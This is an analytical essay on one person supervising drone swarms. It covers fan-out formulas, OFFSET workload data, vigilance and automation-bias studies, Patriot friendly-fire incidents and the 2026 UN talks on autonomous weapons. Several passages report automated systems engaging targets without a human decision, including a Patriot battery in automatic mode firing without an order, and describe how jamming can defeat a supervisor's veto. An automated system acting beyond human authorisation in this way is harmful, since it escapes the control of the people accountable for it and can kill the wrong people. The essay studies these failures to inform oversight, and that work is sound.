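The OFFSET commander could address an order to particular vehicles by call sign, address it to a group by its label, or let a central program called the dispatcher choose suitable vehicles near the place where they were needed. Picking the vehicles by hand gave the commander the most control but took the longest.

The time saved by giving one order to a group, instead of commanding each vehicle separately, grows with the size of the group. If choosing one vehicle and its task takes six seconds, sixty vehicles take six minutes, which is more than half the flight time of an aircraft with a ten-minute battery. A single order to the group still takes about six seconds. On 16 November, the commander issued one tactic intended for close to sixty vehicles.

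Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a smaller system based on the same principle, where one operator directs three to six ground and air vehicles. The operator asks for a result, such as getting a camera on a target, instead of telling a robot to drive ten metres north-east and turn around. The software chooses the robot and route, and the operator can judge the result without following each movement.

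Earlier experiments also suggest that the way a person gives orders affects workload more than the number of vehicles does. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, reports that manual control produced the highest workload. One study in the survey found that more aircraft made the work feel harder. In another, people directed a foraging swarm by either selecting robots or using beacons, and their workload did not change significantly with swarm size.

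A group order saves time only if the supervisor trusts the software to pick the right vehicles. In one of the first OFFSET shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the team realised that the dispatcher would assign either kind to a task. The commander had to find the simulated aircraft in the staging area and launch only those, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety staff standing among the real ones. The commander later described feeling "red lined" when automatic selection was unreliable and they had to specify the vehicles in every order. A swarm display therefore needs to let the supervisor select individual vehicles quickly, even if they spend most of the shift directing groups.

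### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle without their performance falling below an accepted level. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how well a robot tolerates neglect and how much of the user's time it takes up. The usual formula, which Cummings and Mitchell take as their starting point, is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a vehicle before its performance drops below the accepted level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance, including the time to find out what is wrong, decide what to do and give the order.

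Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While one vehicle works alone, the operator has time to help eight others. The first vehicle needs help again just as the operator finishes with the eighth, so it is added to the count. The fan-out, or number of vehicles one operator can handle, is therefore 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9.

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, depends on how well each vehicle is required to perform. An operator can leave a search aircraft alone for longer if it is allowed to drift 200 metres off its route than if it is allowed only 20. The same operator with the same aircraft could therefore have a fan-out of nine on one mission and four on another.

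Nine is also a theoretical maximum that a real operator is unlikely to reach. Helping nine vehicles for 15 seconds each would fill the whole 135-second cycle, leaving the operator no pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Six vehicles would keep this operator busy for 67 per cent of the cycle and seven for 78 per cent, so the operator could handle at most six without exceeding 70 per cent.

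The formula also requires the vehicles to need help strictly in turn. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the divisor:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1

A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator solves another vehicle's problem. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not know that it needs help. Overwork or boredom can cause this loss of awareness, which can last from seconds to minutes. If each vehicle waits an average of 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from nine to 120 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 5. Engineers would have to double the neglect time to 240 seconds to get back to nine.

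The revised formula counts every second a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable if the operator spends those seconds looking at the wrong part of the screen. When vehicles queue for attention, however, the formula overcounts, because the operator is helping one vehicle while another waits, and the same time is counted against both. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone can control.

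In the study's simulated attack on enemy air defences, including waiting time in the calculation lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. A cut of that size would reduce the nine vehicles in the example to three. Even with the operator on the loop, the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. Automation can shorten the queue of decisions, but the operator still has to notice any decision that needs a veto. The simulation always used four aircraft, so these capacities are calculations rather than observed limits.

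Software can also try to direct the operator's attention. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports an experiment in which 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with software that prompted them to switch tasks and helped share out the work. They achieved a better balance of performance and workload with the software. The experiment did not involve a swarm, so it supports the general idea of such prompts but doesn't show how many more drones someone could supervise with them.

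Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found a different weakness in the formula, which is that neglect time combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. If a robot can manage for 120 seconds but a nervous operator checks it every 60, the fan-out in the example falls from nine to 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, even though the robot is just as capable. An operator who overestimates the robot leaves it without help when it needs it. In their study, a model that separated the two times predicted fan-out better than the two most common models, both of which overestimated it. How close a team comes to the fan-out its robots allow therefore depends partly on the operator's judgement.

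### Why a coordinating swarm doesn't fit the formula

Cummings and Mitchell applied fan-out to identical vehicles with independent tasks. If one of these vehicles goes off course, the others do not respond, so each extra vehicle adds to the operator's work. In a swarm, the operator can direct many members with one order, and the members can solve some problems among themselves.

Suppose a supervisor takes 30 seconds to give a group an order, and the group then works alone for 300 seconds. The formula gives 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 groups, regardless of how many drones are in each. The supervisor would have 110 drones in groups of ten or 1,100 in groups of a hundred, although the calculation assumes the same amount of human work in both cases.

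*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, a 2020 paper that includes tests from an earlier OFFSET exercise, describes a swarm of this kind. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the drones keep adjusting their paths so that they spend time in each region in proportion to its priority. The drones continually divide the work among themselves without further orders, so there is no separate neglect time for each one. The researchers argued that this would spare the user the effort of managing each drone, but they had not yet measured the mental workload.

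Dependence between vehicles can also make a swarm harder to supervise than the same number of separate vehicles. When B failed in the river search, the other aircraft took over its areas without the supervisor's help, but A's route grew from 2 km to 19 km, so the supervisor then had to consider A's battery. A fault in a shared system can also affect many vehicles at once. Each time OFFSET's mobile phone network restarted, the team had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. A formula that assumes requests for help are spread evenly over time is of little use when every vehicle needs attention at once.

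For a swarm, counting the separate tasks in progress and the problems that reach the supervisor each hour may be more useful than counting vehicles. A hundred drones that search one valley and replace their own losses could demand less attention than five drones on five unrelated tasks.

### Workload in the OFFSET exercises

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021, during the programme's final exercise. Both had been on the project since 2017 and had helped to develop the system. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech, while a meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these readings into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked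 the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, and 377 of them (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. (The paper gives 3.19 per cent, which is the ratio of overloaded estimates to normal ones.) Each estimate covered five seconds, so overload totalled about 31 minutes in almost 17 hours. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

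The individual shifts suggest that the number of vehicles was not the main cause of overload.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Overloaded estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, in a hotel conference room | Simulated only | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
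| 17 November, 12:00 | 81 real at the main launch, up to 125 simulated at other times | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30, with two commanders | 140 real, later also 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046, for the one commander measured | 0% |

On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted every vehicle moving as soon as possible. The commander started freeing blocked vehicles manually instead of waiting for them to free themselves. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent during the rest of the shift. The vehicles were mostly the same, but the commander gave many more orders and reported much more stress.

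The longest overload came the next day, when the network kept failing and the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue orders that the system did not carry out. For at least those few minutes, a faulty swarm of 30 was therefore harder to supervise than a working swarm three times as large.

The 3.1 per cent figure is less certain than the large number of estimates suggests. The commander's headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and used an average from an existing model. A constant value cannot show when the commander had too much to look at, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the team had no speech data for several shifts. Stress probably pushed some estimates up, because it raises heart rate and breathing. The algorithm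 had also learned from people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

The study had two commanders, both experts on the system, so it can show that such supervision is possible but not how an ordinary soldier would cope. It also didn't test one of the hardest parts of military supervision, judging whether a person is armed. Printed markers represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and the vehicles identified each marker by looking it up in a table.

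A sizeable team supported the commander. Its members watched for safety, changed batteries, revived aircraft and kept the network running, and one sometimes told the commander which tactic to issue and where. It is fair to conclude that one trained person could give the swarm its orders for hours at a time with this support.

### Watching a swarm that grows or shrinks

The number of vehicles in a swarm can change during a mission as some crash and others arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person watching. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. The drones came in four colours, and one vanished partway through each clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

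In the first study, 16 participants watched clips of between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Participants generally reported the same or less workload when the previous swarm had been slightly smaller than when it had been the same size, and the same or more when it had been slightly larger. Whether the swarm had grown or shrunk had little effect on accuracy. Hunt and colleagues call these results "modest but promising".

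The other 18 participants watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 at once. The workload pattern was similar but weaker for shrinking swarms after a change of four, and it disappeared after a change of eight. Accuracy fell after these larger increases and improved after decreases of the same size. One participant reported more stress and worse performance when a large swarm followed a small one.

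Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental "reset" and suggest that designers add drones gradually but remove them in larger steps. The evidence for a reset is thin. They predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its normal level, but the measured differences shrank as the changes grew. They still count the prediction as supported, arguing that something had overridden the effect of the small changes. An equally possible explanation is that the previous clip mattered less when the two clips were very different.

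The experiment is more useful as a warning about accuracy. If eight drones join at once, a supervisor may miss something that would have been obvious a minute earlier. But the participants only watched, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring. A real operator, they note, would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how many drones one person can command.

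### Vehicles launched, vehicles supervised and decisions made

Public claims about how many drones one person can handle often confuse the number of vehicles a team places in the launch area, the number the supervisor keeps track of, and the number of decisions the supervisor makes. For example, a team may place 190 vehicles, while the supervisor keeps track of 110 and makes a dozen decisions.

In its largest OFFSET shift, on 18 November, Adams's team had about 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated, and sent out 110. Two commanders divided the town between them, so neither supervised all 110. That figure is also a total for the whole shift. Because batteries lasted 20 minutes at most, far fewer aircraft may have been in the air at any one moment.

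Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously, with one commander for each group, compared with 110 vehicles sent out on the largest shift in the workload study. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 report by OFFSET's other team, claims that one operator commanded more than 150 autonomous vehicles in the same final exercise. This is the developers' own claim, and the vehicle count doesn't show how many decisions the operator made.

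The number of decisions is harder to establish because one order can contain many or hardly any. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. On 16 November, the commander began by launching a prepared plan with eight tactics, each for several vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander spent a few minutes preparing 14 tactics, then issued them all within about a minute. Counting only the button presses would leave out the time spent deciding what to order.

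Field demonstrations with armed drones have involved much smaller groups. In a US test reported in February 2026, one person was in charge of three armed drones, the same ratio as in the Ukrainian firm Swarmer's first reported success. The ratio does not show whether the person chose a target for each drone or gave one order to all three. Even a person supervising a single drone can leave the choice of target to software. With the Swedish drone that chose its own target in September 2026, the person's known decision was where to draw the search area.

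Scout AI, which sells orchestration software called Fury, has shown a longer chain of actions. According to NextGenDefense, Fury checks a mission plan, gives each vehicle a role, tracks its progress and changes tasks if necessary. These are most of the jobs that the OFFSET commander did or supervised. iHLS describes demonstration footage in which a person's command starts a search-and-destroy mission. Ground vehicles move into hiding and release drones, which find a target. One drone strikes it while another keeps watch. It is unclear whether anyone approved the target before the strike. A company's demonstration of its own product is also weak evidence of how the software would perform against jamming or an opponent who hides.

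The US government is now trying to buy software of this kind. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest worth up to $100 million, run with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the US Navy. The software must turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-based orders into tasks for many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted commanders to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

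A supervisor can set a goal faster in plain language, but checking the plan becomes more important. With a menu, the supervisor has to enter an area and an end time. An order such as "Watch the bridge until dark" leaves the software to determine which bridge, how closely to watch it and when it is dark. The display would have to show those choices before launch, and the supervisor would have to read them. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* questions whether voice orders will speed up command or merely add another layer to the controls.

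The contest's rounds get harder, and companies that fail one drop out. According to a later department update reported in ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. A Navy official involved in the project said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The department plans to publish the results when the contest ends. Useful results would include the number of vehicles working at once, the number of people supporting the operator, and how often the operator had to step in or missed a problem.

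## Whether supervision on the loop amounts to human control

A person on the loop can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. Whether this gives people control over the use of force depends on whether the power to stop works when somebody needs it. The argument that it does has four premises:

- The supervisor knows enough about what the system is doing to recognise a bad attack.
- The supervisor has time to act before the attack happens.
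- The stop order can reach the vehicles, and the supervisor has the authority to give it.
- The supervisor will give the order when it is needed.

If all four premises are true, the system attacks only where a person could have prevented it and chose not to. If one is false, the supervisor can't be relied on to prevent an attack. If each premise held in nine cases out of ten and the failures were unrelated, all four would hold in only about 66 per cent of cases (0.9⁴). In a real battle the failures would probably coincide, which would raise that percentage, but they would do so at the worst moments, when the enemy is jamming the radio and many things are happening at once.

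### What the supervisor knows

A supervisor who sends a swarm to hunt tanks in a valley doesn't know beforehand which tanks it will attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where. A supervisor on the loop can in principle make up for this by watching each attack develop, but people are poor at watching for rare events.

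Mackworth (1948) ran the experiment in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and, about two dozen times an hour, jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which the rate changed little.

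Mackworth's participants had no other tasks, but those in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) did. In a flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They also did well when watching the gauges was their only task. The lapses therefore came less from laziness than from a fairly sensible choice to look elsewhere, and a swarm supervisor also has much else to attend to, including launches, batteries and blocked vehicles.

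Neither experiment involved a swarm, and a swarm's software can flag unusual events so that supervisors don't have to watch a map for hours. But it can flag only the problems it recognises. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, the display shows a tank and the supervisor gets no alert about the error.

A similar mistake killed two British airmen in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down their Tornado as it returned from Iraq. According to a summary of the board of inquiry's findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. The criteria for that classification were very broad, covering missiles found anywhere in the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado also failed to answer the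 battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They based that decision on the machine's wrong classification, so having humans in the loop, which is supposed to be the safer arrangement, did not prevent the error. The board found that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

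One reply is that a supervisor doesn't need to know everything. An artillery officer seldom sees the target either, but knows roughly what a shell will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar argument at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This standard is easier to meet than watching every drone, but a supervisor who can see where the drones are and doesn't know what their software might mistake for a tank would still fail it.

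### Fifteen seconds per request

The time a supervisor has for each request depends partly on how many vehicles are sending them. If 20 vehicles each send one request every five minutes, the supervisor receives 240 requests an hour and has an average of 15 seconds for each.

In fifteen seconds, a supervisor may be able to compare a picture with a description of the target, but not to ask a neighbouring unit whether it has soldiers there or see whether the people beside a truck walk away. Spending all fifteen seconds on each request would also leave no time for other work. To stay below the 70 per cent workload that Cummings and Mitchell treat as a warning level, the supervisor would have to spend less than ten and a half seconds on each request.

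Requests don't arrive evenly, either. If they come at random, two or more will arrive in about a quarter of 15-second intervals, and some will have to wait. The table shows the average delay if every request takes the same time to handle.

| Time spent on each request | Share of time busy | Average wait in the queue | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 53% | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
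| 10 seconds | 67% | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 80% | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 14 seconds | 93% | 98 seconds | 112 seconds |

If a supervisor thinks about each request for 14 seconds instead of 10, the wait becomes almost ten times as long. A supervisor who is careful with each request therefore has less control over the group.

The delay is most harmful when the supervisor is on the loop, because a vehicle that gets no answer proceeds with its action. If the veto period were 30 seconds, as in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, and each request took 12 seconds, the average answer would come six seconds too late. The supervisor would have to skip some requests or read them faster.

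Sorting the requests would help a lot. If only one in ten proposes an attack and the display puts those first, the supervisor has 24 attack requests to judge in an hour, or one every 150 seconds on average. But this relies on the software to recognise which requests matter, and the problem of rare errors remains. If one request in a hundred is wrong, the supervisor sees two or three wrong ones an hour among 240, about a tenth as often as Mackworth's pointer made its double jump.

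### The link and the authority to stop

Jamming holds back a swarm that needs approval for each attack, but it can remove an on-the-loop supervisor's veto and leave the attack untouched.

A designer can program the swarm to stop attacking when it loses contact, but short bursts of jamming could defeat this too. If the vehicles wait for 60 seconds of silence before treating the link as lost, a 40-second burst could cover an entire 30-second veto period without triggering the lost-link response. A safer design starts the veto period only when the supervisor's station confirms that it has received the request, and cancels the attack if contact drops before the period ends. But this swarm needs a working link for every attack, so it gives up much of the resistance to jamming that made autonomy attractive.

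Another answer is to make the weapon stop by itself. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or neutralise themselves. A weapon that nobody could deactivate might therefore satisfy the draft if it could destroy or neutralise itself. Self-deactivation usefully limits how long an attack can last, but it works whether or not anyone is supervising.

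Even with a perfect link, a supervisor needs the authority to use it and must know how the machine will respond to an order. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the air defenders had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that a headquarters that saw the false track told the battery to bring its launchers to readiness. By this account, the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, although the people with the authority to decide had never ordered it to fire.

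### Whether the supervisor will use the override

People also tend to defer to machines that are usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, about two-thirds of responses followed it, even though other instruments in view contradicted it and the students had learned that those instruments were always right.

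The Patriot record gives little reason to think that soldiers would be more careful than students in a laboratory, who risk nothing. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

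With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Operators who fired on every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

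Supervisors may also hesitate to stop an attack because of the consequences, even if they know about automation bias. Someone who wrongly stops a defensive gun may die with the rest of the crew, whereas a wrong shot usually harms people elsewhere. If an offensive swarm has a single stop order for the whole group, a supervisor may not think one doubtful target justifies abandoning nine good ones.

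Supervisors often do intervene, which is the best evidence on the other side. The OFFSET commander, for example, freed blocked vehicles by hand when the system could have managed alone. Training can therefore raise or lower supervisors' trust in the system. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need to understand an AI system's limits and recognise when not to delegate, instead of defaulting to its judgment. The experts' 2025 draft asks states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which implies that some will remain.

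### Control before launch

Many governments reply that people exercise most of their control before the weapon is in use, by testing it, training its crew, writing rules of engagement and limiting the area, duration and types of target. Israel told the Geneva talks that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Canada also accepted indirect control, through measures that people take before or during an attack.

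Limits on the number of attacks can cap the damage even if nobody is paying attention. Ten drones with one warhead each could make ten mistaken attacks, but only three if the swarm has to stop after three attacks until somebody renews its authority. Norway argued for this kind of limit in Geneva, and the experts' 2025 draft listed the number of engagements alongside target types, duration and area. The chair's later proposal dropped the number, although Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the number restored.

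But if the limits provide the control, the person on the loop is only a backstop, and an unsupervised weapon with tight limits may be under better control than a supervised one with loose limits. For example, it is easier to take responsibility for a swarm that has no link to a supervisor but attacks only radar vehicles, within one square kilometre and for ten minutes, than for a supervised swarm that attacks trucks across a hundred square kilometres all afternoon.

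Early decisions can also go out of date. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Norway pointed out that the law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a state could decide in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful and treat that decision as sufficient, regardless of how well it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

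Control before launch also depends on whether institutions exercise it, and a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do. GAO surveyed ten officials involved in ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, a practice the principles encourage.

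The survey doesn't show that three in ten American autonomous weapons will go unmonitored, because "don't know" doesn't mean "no", some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as for identifying targets. But a test only shows how a weapon behaved at the time. If nobody tracks how it behaves after a software update or in a new landscape, its supervisor may be relying on results that no longer apply.

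The office responsible for these principles is also understaffed. Military Times reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and define more clearly the role of the council that coordinates this work.

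### Attacks too fast for approval

Defence against fast attacks raises a different problem, because nobody may have time even for a veto. Singapore made this argument against a proposal that people must be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate described an air-defence system that faces threats arriving within seconds and said that nobody could intervene meaningfully in that time. When a ship's gun has 20 seconds to destroy a missile, automatic fire may be the only way to keep the ship from being hit.

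This argument is persuasive for the gun, but even on this argument, nobody controls the individual shot. Human control consists of deciding when to switch the gun on, where to point it and what counts as a threat. The argument also justifies little outside defence. An army that sends a swarm to look for tanks chooses when to begin and can often wait for a person to approve an attack. Speed alone can't justify letting such a swarm attack without approval, although jamming might.

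Even in air defence, people sometimes have more time than the procedure suggests. The Patriot crew had only about a minute before they expected the missile to hit, but waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. Norway replied to Singapore that the proposal did not demand constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at some point, somebody must be able to apply it to the system at that point. For a gun that is already firing at a missile, that point may have passed, but a swarm on a 20-minute flight to its targets may reach it several times.

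### What would make control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude supervision that is only nominal. Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting it in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Roff and Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. By that standard, a person on the loop has meaningful control only if the premises about knowledge, time, link and readiness hold in practice.

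"Meaningful human control" is hard to apply, though easy to support, because there is no agreed test for "meaningful". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, says a key component is an adequate understanding of a system's effects in its context of use. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

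The ICRC focuses on effects and targets. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously risk breaking the law. Such a weapon might, for example, attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A supervisor would then need to know much less, because these targets remain military objects, unlike a truck or a bus that may be one for only an hour. The restriction therefore supports the knowledge premise more than a better display would.

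Under the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the commander's decisions before launch may be enough. At that stage, the commander has time to think and can consult lawyers. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so an outsider can't easily show that a particular attack involved too little human judgment. Russia also says that human control is important, but wants each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Both countries oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

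Britain prefers to consider a weapon's whole life cycle. Its delegate warned in Geneva that focusing too much on one stage would miss other kinds of governance that support lawful fighting. This approach addresses the concern that a supervisor can't do everything. Norway and Pakistan also accept indirect control, but insist that people must remain able to carry out their decisions. They disagree with Israel in particular over whether good limits set beforehand can ever be enough on their own. Norway thinks they sometimes can, but not where changing circumstances require a new judgment.

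### The UN text and the November 2026 decision

These arguments shaped the UN negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of experts from member governments wrote elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

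The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it was unclear how much this required. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether the phrase acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control before the system selects a target. The draft partly supported that reading, because its measures included timely deactivation as well as limits on targets, time and area.

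At the September 2026 session, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", with a separate paragraph on context. Israel supported the change because the earlier wording could suggest ongoing human control over an operating weapon. Norway considered the new order a major concession. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" directly before it might be read as something a machine could exercise over itself.

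The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, describes how people exercise that control and judgment, and adds measures to reduce risks and assign responsibility. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase.

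In the same transcript, the chair explained that the text covers weapons according to what they can do, not what they were designed for. Much like the American directive, the text distinguishes between a particular formation that people have selected and a category of targets from which the system chooses. A swarm ordered to destroy any tank of one model within a defined area would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even if a supervisor could stop it.

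The final text is weaker on what the supervisor has to understand. The ICRC had urged the experts to keep requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Partway through the last week, the chair softened a related provision so that states would ensure only that people *can* understand a system. He explained in another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The four requirements then disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which also lost its references to design, development and ethics. A state could follow this text and give a supervisor a system whose mistakes nobody can explain, although existing law would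 still forbid indiscriminate attacks.

Supporters of a treaty nevertheless thought the text strong enough to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour by September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. France and Germany had already joined 40 other states in calling an earlier draft ready for negotiation, and Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for staying out. In October, according to the ICRC, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the General Assembly has many more members than the convention and the resolution may have asked less of them.

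The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The options include a binding protocol to the convention.

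The convention works by consensus, so a large majority could not force a stronger decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on The Guardian and the Associated Press, puts the number in favour above 100. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although Ukraine's forces are among those with the most to gain from autonomous drones.

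Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Until 2028, governments will continue to decide for themselves, within the limits of existing humanitarian law, how much a supervisor must know, how long a veto period should last and what a weapon does when the link fails.

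## How civil rules treat one pilot with many aircraft

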